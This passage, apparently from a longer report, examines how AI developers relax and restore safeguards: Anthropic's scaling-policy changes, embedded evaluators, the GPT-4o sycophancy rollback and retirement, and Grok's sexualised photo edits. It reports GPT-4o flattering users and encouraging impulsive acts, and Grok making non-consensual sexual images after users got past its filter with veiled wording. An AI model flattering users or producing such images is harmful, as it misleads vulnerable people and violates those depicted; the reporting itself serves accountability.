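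There is no public sign that OpenAI has used the adjustment clause, and using it would have required an announcement. In a later document on how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. But a company can also loosen a requirement without such a clause, by issuing a new version of the whole policy.

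Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and other leading developers followed with frameworks of their own. Anthropic has since revised its policy several times. According to GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each one required, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

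On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security requirement for ASL-3, its safety level for models that could seriously help someone build a biological weapon. The company no longer had to protect model weights against theft by employees whose work already gave them access to the systems that handle the weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

By then, Anthropic had also dropped a 2023 commitment to define ASL-4, including the tests that would give early warning of it, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the policy in force when Claude Opus 4 came out had general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but no such tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The main version history did not mention the removal, although a marked-up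 copy linked from the same page did.

A company can relax its safety policy without a rival doing so first. In May 2025 Anthropic was about to have to put a safeguard in place, and complying would have taken time and money, which is reason enough to trim a requirement.

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic released version 3.0 of its safety policy and dropped the commitment to pause. According to GovAI, the main justification was a collective action problem, in which each party acting sensibly for itself leaves everyone worse off. Catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do, and Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

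Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". It also sets out a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review of those reports. Anthropic (2026) presented the update as a way to "reinforce what has worked well to date" and make its decisions more transparent.

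Anthropic has since tightened some of the procedure. According to its change log, version 3.2 in April gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to approve Anthropic's choice of external reviewers. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still had the appendix on competitors, and there is no sign that the old commitment to pause has returned.

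### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

OpenAI's third condition is a test of marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds beyond the risk from systems people can already use. The idea is sound, because withholding something that anyone can get elsewhere protects nobody.

Limiting the risk that each release adds doesn't limit the total, because each release can raise the baseline for the next. Suppose the risk from available systems is 20 on some scale and every developer refuses to add more than 5. One company releases a model that raises the risk to 25, so the next company may raise it to 30. After six such releases the risk is 50, and no company has broken its rule. If each release adds at most *t*, *n* releases can raise the total by *n* × *t*. If the developers had all measured against the original 20, the second release would have exceeded the limit.

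The reasoning that leads a company to drop a safeguard after a rival does can also keep both companies from restoring it. For example, two companies might each host a model that could help with hacking, protected by a filter. If one company drops its filter, attackers move to its model. The other can then truthfully say that its own filter prevents little, so it drops that too. If the first company later considers restoring its filter, attackers would just switch to the second model. Each company can truthfully say that restoring its own filter would achieve almost nothing, although restoring both would achieve a great deal.

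OpenAI's fourth condition slows this process but doesn't stop it. If a rival's safeguards fall from 80 to 50 on a scale of strictness, OpenAI could lower its own to 55 and still be more protective. If the rival then falls to 40, OpenAI could go to 45. The third condition doesn't prevent this, because OpenAI would judge each adjustment separately and could find that neither adds much risk.

A developer could make the test safer by asking whether the systems in the baseline can still be withdrawn. Copies of an open-weight model will stay in circulation, so a similar hosted model adds little risk for as long as it exists. But a rival could fix its own hosted model next week, which would lower the baseline. A relaxation that relies on such a model should end when the rival restores its safeguards. OpenAI could have added this condition without weakening the clause's main purpose.

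### Two companies and one safeguard

Numbers make the collective action problem easier to judge. Suppose two developers, A and B, each run a safety test that delays every release by a month. Each developer's payoff, in arbitrary units per month, combines its revenue, its reputation and its own potential losses from an accident.

| | B keeps the test | B drops the test |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the test | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 6, B gets 13 |
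| A drops the test | A gets 13, B gets 6 | A gets 8, B gets 8 |

If B keeps the test, A gets 13 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If B drops the test, A gets 8 by dropping it too and 6 by keeping it. A does better by dropping the test whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. In this prisoner's dilemma, both drop the test and get 8, although each would get 10 if both kept it.

Now suppose both companies regret dropping the test. If A restores it alone, A's payoff falls from 8 to 6 while B's rises from 8 to 13. B faces the same choice, so both wait. The table also leaves out the public, which may lose far more than either company when both drop the test, but neither company factors that loss into its decision.

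If B promises to restore its test as soon as A does, and A is certain that B will keep its word, A gets 10 by restoring its own test and 8 by not restoring it. If A instead thinks B will follow with probability *p*, restoring is worth 10*p* + 6(1 − *p*), or 6 + 4*p*, which exceeds 8 only when *p* is above one half. A has reason to doubt the promise, because once A has restored its test, B gets 13 by breaking the promise and 10 by keeping it.

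B has less reason to cheat if A can see whether B runs the test and will drop its own in response. If B cheats, it gains 3 a month until A notices, then loses 2 a month once both are back at 8. Cheating therefore leaves B ahead only over periods shorter than two and a half months if A takes one month to notice, or fifteen months if A takes six. A developer that expects the race to last about a year would cheat under slow inspection and keep its word under fast inspection.

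The answer also depends on the payoff of 13 for relaxing alone. If an accident at either company would damage the whole industry, that payoff might be only 9. Each company would then do best to keep the test as long as its rival did, and would need only reassurance that the rival would keep it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute with a similar case, called "Trust", in which both sides would rather pause but fear that the other won't. In another case, "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. Which case applies depends on the gap between the two sides, the size of the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and how sure they are that there is a prize to win.

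In practice there are also more than two developers, so one that refuses to match the others can undo an arrangement among them. Compliance is also hard to verify. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed underground ones, which nobody could reliably detect from a distance. The New Indian Express compares this with AI: from outside, a data centre training a new model looks just like one answering questions about recipes. An inspector has to be inside the company to check a promise about training.

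### Anthropic's defence and its critics

Anthropic's defence of version 3.0 essentially corresponds to the lower right corner of that table. The argument is that a company that pauses while others continue loses ground without giving the public a safer model, because less careful developers set the pace. Its defenders add that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

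The obvious objection is that a commitment that lapses when rivals press ahead lapses when it matters. Anthropic's original pledge was unconditional, and critics point out that the company could have written "we will pause if the others do" if it had meant that. A conditional pledge can also be empty. Anthropic later pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same, and *Same Song, New Ticker*, a June 2026 post on the software blog Tech Trenches, called this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". In the two-company example, such a pledge is useful if each company can check whether the other has complied. Anthropic had not proposed a way to check by June 2026.

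Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives the broader defence. He accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but says Anthropic counteracts it with a "Race to the Top", partly through recruitment. When new employees chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always then take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. In the example, a company that keeps its safeguard when its rival does not gets more than 6, because it attracts better staff.

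He admits a tension in this, since the race to the top works best for the leading company, and staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy closely, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws other companies into a race towards superintelligence along with the race to the top, and he considers its "top" woefully inadequate. He also suspects that some candidates mention a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its competitors about what matters to recruits.

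Anthropic can point to sacrifices it has made. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's claim that the company held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. Tech Trenches dates the delay from February to June and quotes his estimate that it probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic was therefore delaying Mythos when it dropped its promise to hold models back. But the delay applied to general release, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using Mythos by April.

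Amodei also writes that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would recognise that moment. In its 2023 commitment, Anthropic had at least put in writing that it would pause when a model was about to reach a level for which the safeguards weren't ready.

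### A safeguard that rivals matched

Competitors can also copy each other's improvements, as they did with safety frameworks after 2023. A more recent case involves the kind of inspection that the two-company example requires. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside banks, and called the step the key to verifying any promise about the pace of development.

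Anthropic committed to giving evaluators employee-like access without waiting for a rival to do the same. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman called this a good idea the same day and said OpenAI would adopt it too. OpenAI could have used the time to get ahead but chose to follow.

The pledge committed Anthropic to less than a pause would have, though. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that the only thing Anthropic had promised to do alone was to let others watch it, while slowing down still depended on other companies and governments. Amodei wanted the US government to grant an antitrust exemption first, so that competitors could discuss limits on the pace of progress. Without one, two companies that both wanted to slow down might break the law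 by agreeing to do so.

Both companies have partly delivered. Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't block METR's publications, but it can ask METR to remove certain information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators at Anthropic's lowest tier of access still need the company's permission to publish.

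The company's choice of the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator was more awkward. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the company will fund Accenture's work directly and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

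OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz later wrote that neither company was giving evaluators the full employee-like access promised, which he attributed partly to both wanting to protect their intellectual property.

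OpenAI matched the announcement within a day and part of the substance within about two months. By the example's arithmetic, if a rival's inspectors arrive after two months and see only part of the company, the company could be better off cheating for half a year or more. But two months is fast for a safety practice that no law required.

### The November 2026 pause

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. The company had also planned to begin pretraining its next model in November, but it would now wait until January, a delay of six weeks or more. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company did this mainly to secure the model weights and improve alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it. OpenAI's training pauses earlier in 2026, by contrast,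 came after its agents had misbehaved.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay will last longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* lists some of the work:

- Anthropic has moved dozens of people from model training and related teams to security, alignment and monitoring, and the total will be well over 100.
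- It has set up restricted computing environments that make its most sensitive weights harder to steal.
- It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.
- It is reviewing its training data to improve alignment.

Anthropic's hold on releases covers some of its frontier models and lasts until it can better detect and prevent misuse. The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants a law requiring every developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

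The Tech Trenches blogger doubts much of this, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The company had also already disclosed the delay, telling prospective investors in a 26 October filing that it had recently postponed a new model's pretraining for more than a month. The blogger lists the products Anthropic kept releasing: Claude Opus 5.5 in September, then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before the company's stock market debut. The blogger still believes that something was delayed, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

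The delay is also small compared with how much Anthropic is speeding up. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, cites METR's estimate that the company is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay. But even if all progress stopped for six weeks, on that estimate the other 46 weeks of the year would equal 92 weeks at the old speed, about 77% more progress than in the previous year.

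Investors did not treat the pause as a serious loss, and Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day. The rise does not show that investors approved of the pause, because an index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forces some funds to buy. But it gives no support to the idea that the market punishes a company for holding back alone, which the 6 in the example assumes. A better test would be whether customers leave for a rival's newer model in the spring.

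The announcement restored part of what Anthropic had given up nine months earlier, but only for one model and one set of releases. Amodei proposes to put the general rule into law by "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety and security. That is close to the commitment Anthropic dropped in February, except that it would bind every developer. If Congress passed it, A and B could both return to 10 without trusting each other. Until then, Anthropic can end the pause whenever it is satisfied, and it is not yet known whether its rivals will match the pause.

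The METR researchers inside Anthropic could check the January start date and the 14-day rule if their access extends that far. OpenAI would then have a more reliable source than Anthropic's own statements when deciding whether to follow.

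## GPT-4o: an update undone in days and a retirement undone by users

OpenAI needed nobody's agreement to withdraw a faulty update to GPT-4o in April 2025, whereas a company that wants to restore a safeguard its rivals have dropped may have to wait for them. OpenAI restored the earlier version about four days after the update reached all users. In August it tried to withdraw GPT-4o altogether, but users made it reverse that decision in about a day.

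### An update that passed its checks

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT. The April update combined several changes, including greater use of user feedback, better memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each had looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI concluded that together they probably made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

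One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means the answer has a real fault, but users' feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 9 for quality and 4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 7 and 9. If quality makes up 90% of the total score, the honest answer scores higher, 8.5 to 7.2. If quality makes up 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.8 to 7.0, and training makes flattery more common, even though the developer still rewards quality and has not decided to drop anything. OpenAI has not published the real proportions.

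The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it answered that the idea had potential.

The update had passed OpenAI's tests of maths, coding and chat quality. It had also done well in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new version while the rest keep the old one. OpenAI's safety tests mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests that could block a launch measured sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than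 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

According to OpenAI, some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss that problem. If so, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests. Both accounts say OpenAI launched the update because the trial users liked it. Four employees added that those users were also more likely to come back every day. OpenAI later said the launch was "the wrong call".

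### Five days in April

- On Friday 25 April OpenAI finished releasing the update, which it had begun to roll out the day before. Users began complaining right away.
- Over the weekend the company watched the complaints and its own data. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery.
- On Monday 28 April it began the rollback, returning ChatGPT to the previous version of the model. Staff from several teams met in an improvised war room to find the cause.
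- On Tuesday 29 April Sam Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow, hopefully the same day, as Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reported.
- By Wednesday 30 April OpenAI had finished, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

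OpenAI could do this because it hosted the model and still had a version from late March that was nearly as capable. The new instructions were only a stopgap because, as with the goblin metaphors, they left the weights unchanged. OpenAI made the full switch over about a day to keep the service stable.

The March version that OpenAI restored was also too agreeable. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included that version, had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding by going back further. The rollback therefore removed only the worst of the sycophancy. Experts told Fortune (2025) that a full fix would take more substantial changes to how developers train models. OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, was less validating and pushed back against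 delusional thinking, but it arrived 100 days after free users got the March version back.

### People who had already acted on the answers

The rollback also could not help anyone who had already acted on the model's encouragement. OpenAI did not mention contacting these people in its two posts, and nobody has published an estimate of how many there were. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users acted on a bad answer, that would be 5,000 people.

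There is better evidence that sycophantic versions did harm over a longer period. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The reporters did not attribute these cases to the April update, and described the chatbot as a "yes-man echo chamber" for some people throughout the spring and summer. If they are right, many people were at risk from the version OpenAI had restored.

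Less dramatic errors are harder to count because a person who gets a wrong answer may never learn that the model was at fault. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared a model that always echoed the user's beliefs with one that corrected mistaken ones, and found that the sycophantic model misled novices in problem-solving tasks.

OpenAI promised several changes on 2 May:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process.
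- It could now block a launch over problems of behaviour, such as hallucination, deception or personality, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B test looked good.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers who had agreed to test them.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

These promises go further than restoring the old reward signal, because OpenAI had no sycophancy test to put back, but outsiders can't easily check them. The commercial pressure behind the April decision continued, since an internal memo in October set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

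### OpenAI removes GPT-4o and brings it back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. Existing conversations switched to the new model automatically. Willison (2025) found in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that OpenAI had allowed no transition period. One aim was to spare users a confusing menu of models.

The change also improved safety. OpenAI had admitted days earlier that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media later found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

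Many users hated it. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user, whose post got 10,000 upvotes, saying GPT-4o had helped them through "anxiety, depression, and some of the darkest periods of my life". On 8 August Altman replied "ok, we hear you all on 4o" and promised to bring the model back for subscribers. By 12 August every paying customer could select it again, and he promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Free users had to stay with GPT-5.

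Bringing GPT-4o back thus gave paying users access to a less safe model because they preferred it. OpenAI restored some protection in September, when ChatGPT began switching sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, regardless of which one the user had chosen. Altman then announced on 14 October that a new version would have a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). He said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues. A model can be warm without being sycophantic, but user preferences, which had misled OpenAI in April, were again shaping its models.

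On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that feedback from GPT-4o's users had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that is a share of the 800 million weekly users that Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, it comes to about 800,000 people. This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Business customers kept GPT-4o inside their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

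| | April 2025 update | GPT-4o, August 2025 | GPT-4o, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long users had had it | Three or four days | 451 days as the default model | 641 days since its launch |
| Notice of withdrawal | None | None | 15 days |
| What they got instead | The familiar version from March | GPT-5, which many found cold | GPT-5.2, with adjustable warmth |
| Result | Stayed withdrawn | Back for paying users within days | Stayed withdrawn from ChatGPT |

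Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's API. OpenAI planned to end access to the oldest version there on 23 October 2026, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), from the small technology site Digital Matters, gives 14 January 2027 as the date for GPT-4o as a whole.

### What users said they had lost

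Removing GPT-4o in August was technically no harder than rolling back the April update, but it was much harder in practice. Three studies of the protest help explain why.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English #keep4o posts on X from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed a relationship with the model, such as friendship or emotional support, and 13% described depending on it for work. Some users had named it and did not think it could survive a change of model: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Users of the companion app Replika had grieved similarly when the app changed in 2023.

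Lai also found that 27.7% of posts that mentioned losing the choice of model contained demands for rights or consent, compared with 14.9% of other posts, but they weren't significantly more likely to express grief. The study covers only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users.

The proportion who express attachment may depend a lot on the community. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, examined 150 posts from the first two days and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito argues that attachment leaves providers and regulators less time to change a model's behaviour, because users come to see a safety update as the loss of a companion. The sample is small, and the study can't test that claim because it did not follow users over time or ask them about safety rules.

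*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used a much larger sample of 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, coded the posts, and Wu has so far published only preliminary checks of the coding's reliability. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% cited its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent alternative.

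Some of these users objected to safeguards as well as to the retirement. Of the posts that made a demand, 21% opposed changes to the model's behaviour, a category that includes the rerouting of sensitive conversations, safety mechanisms and other restrictions. Unlike the Pentagon's staff, these users had come to rely on the behaviour OpenAI was trying to change.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead users to actively oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety concern. The paper interprets the protest as grief, not as a rational assessment of lost capability. Lai's results suggest this is only partly right, because a protester whose business relied on GPT-4o had a practical complaint. Grief over a lost companion also harms the person, whatever its cause, and OpenAI added to it in August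 by giving no warning.

Wu found that protest posts peaked around the retirement in February 2026, even though paying users had had six months to move to another model and two weeks' formal notice. OpenAI retired the model anyway. By then the company had newer models with a warmer style, and few customers still used GPT-4o. Users' dependence had delayed the withdrawal by 190 days, roughly as long as the US military took to remove Claude.

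Some campaigners now want OpenAI to publish the weights of GPT-4o. A supporter known as BlueBeba proposed this on 7 October 2026, arguing that if the model is too old to offer, OpenAI has no reason to treat it as too valuable to release. Publishing the weights would take OpenAI little computing, and users could keep their companion for as long as they liked. But OpenAI would no longer be able to reroute a dangerous conversation or withdraw the model again.

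### When a rollback works

As with the goblin metaphors, somebody has to notice the fault while a good earlier version still exists. In April users noticed within hours because the flattery was absurd, but the milder flattery in the March version was harder to recognise. Altman had received puzzling emails in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person had, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. People who enjoy a fault have little reason to report it, and their enjoyment may count as a success in an A/B test.

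Each improvement a provider makes reduces the value of an earlier version, which is why OpenAI rolled back only as far as the March version. Keeping old models in service also takes up computing capacity. Wu notes that OpenAI never released a fixed copy of the later GPT-4o through its programming interface, where the newest fixed version dates from November 2024. Developers who preferred the later version could not go back to it on their own.

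Finally, the provider has to want to go back. OpenAI had reason to in April, when its most vocal users were mocking the update. In August customers wanted the less safe model, and OpenAI gave it to those who paid. A relaxed safeguard is hardest to roll back when customers like it, and the March version came close to that case. OpenAI kept the March version as the default after the rollback and made its safety improvements in a new model.

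## Grok's image editor: restrictions that returned in stages

After users began undressing people in photographs with its chatbot Grok, xAI tightened the rules in stages over about three weeks. Tests in the following months still produced sexualised images of real people. Because it hosted the model, xAI could have acted as quickly as OpenAI, which undid its faulty GPT-4o update within days.

### An edit button without a working filter

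Grok has its own website and app, and it also answers users publicly from an account on X, the social network that Elon Musk merged with xAI in 2025. Just before Christmas 2025, Grok gained a button for editing any picture on X, according to an AFP report in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*, and complaints soon followed. Users were asking Grok to undress women and children in real photographs, or to put them in bikinis and sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that Musk joined in at first, reposting pictures of himself and others, including Bill Gates, in bikinis.

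It is hard to say whether xAI dropped a safeguard or never had one. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built", for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Some of the permissiveness was policy, since the system had "spicy" modes and Musk had said that Grok might allow nudity at the level of an R-rated film, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026).

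Few people were in a position to object. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users a month. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services. X had filed three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item".

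### How many images

Two estimates of how many sexualised images Grok had made appeared in January. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days from 29 December. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sample as sexualised, which implies a total of about 3 million. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that CCDH estimated about 23,000 of these showed children, or one every 41 seconds.

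The two estimates are compatible, because the Times counted only women, over a shorter period, and meant its figure to be conservative. CCDH's is the better guide to the total, but it uses a broad definition that counts people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. CCDH also did not examine the original photographs or the requests, so it could not tell who had consented. Some of the 3 million were presumably jokes like Musk's.

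The estimate for children rests on only about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, which doesn't account for images that the software misjudged. Specialists at the Canadian Center for Child Protection later used links that CCDH had collected to identify 65 cases in which Grok had sexualised children, according to The Indian Express' *Despite pledges from Musk, child sexual abuse material persists on X*. These were spot checks, so 65 is a minimum and doesn't contradict the larger estimate.

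### Three measures under one name

Most of the early response came within ten days:

- On 5 January Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, contacted X and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*.
- On 8 and 9 January X limited Grok's image feature to paying users, by the account of the news aggregator Particle's *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*.
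- On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation.
- On 14 January X restricted the feature itself. The January measures included a block in countries where such images are illegal and a ban on editing real people into revealing clothing, according to Particle's *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*.
- On 15 January Ofcom called the restrictions a "welcome development" and continued its investigation, CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* notes.

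Indonesia and Malaysia had meanwhile become the first countries to act against Grok. Social Media Today's *X’s Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* attributes xAI's change of course to the threat of more national bans.

News reports called all of these measures restrictions, but they protected different people.

| Measure | Who or what it stopped | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
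| Paywall | Users who would not pay | Anyone with a subscription could still undress a stranger |
| Block by country | Users whose connection appeared to come from that country | Users elsewhere could still edit a photograph of someone who lives there |
| Block for everyone | Requests that the filter recognised as putting real people in revealing clothing | Reworded requests, and any version of Grok without the same filter |

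The paywall probably reduced the number of images greatly, and payment records make abuse easier to trace. But it also made the feature a subscriber benefit. The country block depends on the user's location, but the harm falls on the person in the picture, who may live elsewhere. A French block does little for a woman in Paris if someone in another country can edit her holiday photographs and post them on the same network. Users can also hide their location with a virtual private network.

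Only a block on all users restores the missing safeguard, and a rule to that effect came about three weeks after the first complaints. The delay mattered because Grok was making about 270,000 sexualised images a day, by CCDH's estimate. If that rate held, it made about a million more between Ofcom's first contact on 5 January and the end of CCDH's count on 8 January.

Even the general block did not cover every version of Grok at first. Eight days after X announced it, Engadget noted that the standalone app reportedly still undressed real people in images. Ofcom says xAI restricted that service too, after Ofcom raised the matter.

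### Later tests

Reuters tested Grok in early February and found that it still sexualised pictures of people, even when the reporters said the subjects had not consented (cited in CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*). X had said three weeks earlier that it had fixed the problem.

WIRED checked again in June, reviewing hundreds of public links to images on Grok's website. Dozens led to sexualised pictures or videos, including some of real people who had not agreed to them. According to InternetUA's summary, users got past the filter by describing a scene in veiled terms instead of asking for nudity. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that guides to doing this circulated openly. Some of the images disappeared after WIRED asked about them.

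WIRED's evidence is less direct than the Reuters test. An image still on the website in June could date from before the restrictions, which would be evidence of poor clean-up rather than a failing filter. But people had shared some of the links on X within days of the review, and users would not have needed workarounds before the filter existed. The links were not a random sample, so "dozens out of hundreds" is a poor guide to how often Grok failed.

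Grok did worse than others. According to InternetUA, ChatGPT and Claude refused comparable requests at once. Social Media Today argues that no company can block such requests completely, because people can phrase them in endless ways, but that is true of any filter and does not explain the difference. xAI could also have stopped Grok from editing photographs of people altogether, though this would have blocked harmless uses too.

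The safeguard has been formally restored but is only partly effective. The number of images on X has very probably fallen since X stopped Grok's account from posting them, but how far the risk has fallen in the app is unknown. Nobody has published a count for a later month that is comparable to CCDH's.

### Slow regulators and quicker courts

Ofcom's case shows that a law can cover one part of a product and not another. The Online Safety Act covers X, where users see each other's posts, but not all chatbots. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom determined on 3 February that xAI was outside its investigation, so it could pursue the spread of images on X but not their creation in the standalone app. Ofcom's researchers then tested X and Grok in February and March, using accounts it controlled.

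By 14 October, Ofcom had still not issued a provisional finding. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that it had narrowed the case to illegal content, partly because X had fixed a different fault as soon as Ofcom raised it. That fault had let some accounts see pornography without proving that their owners were adults. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

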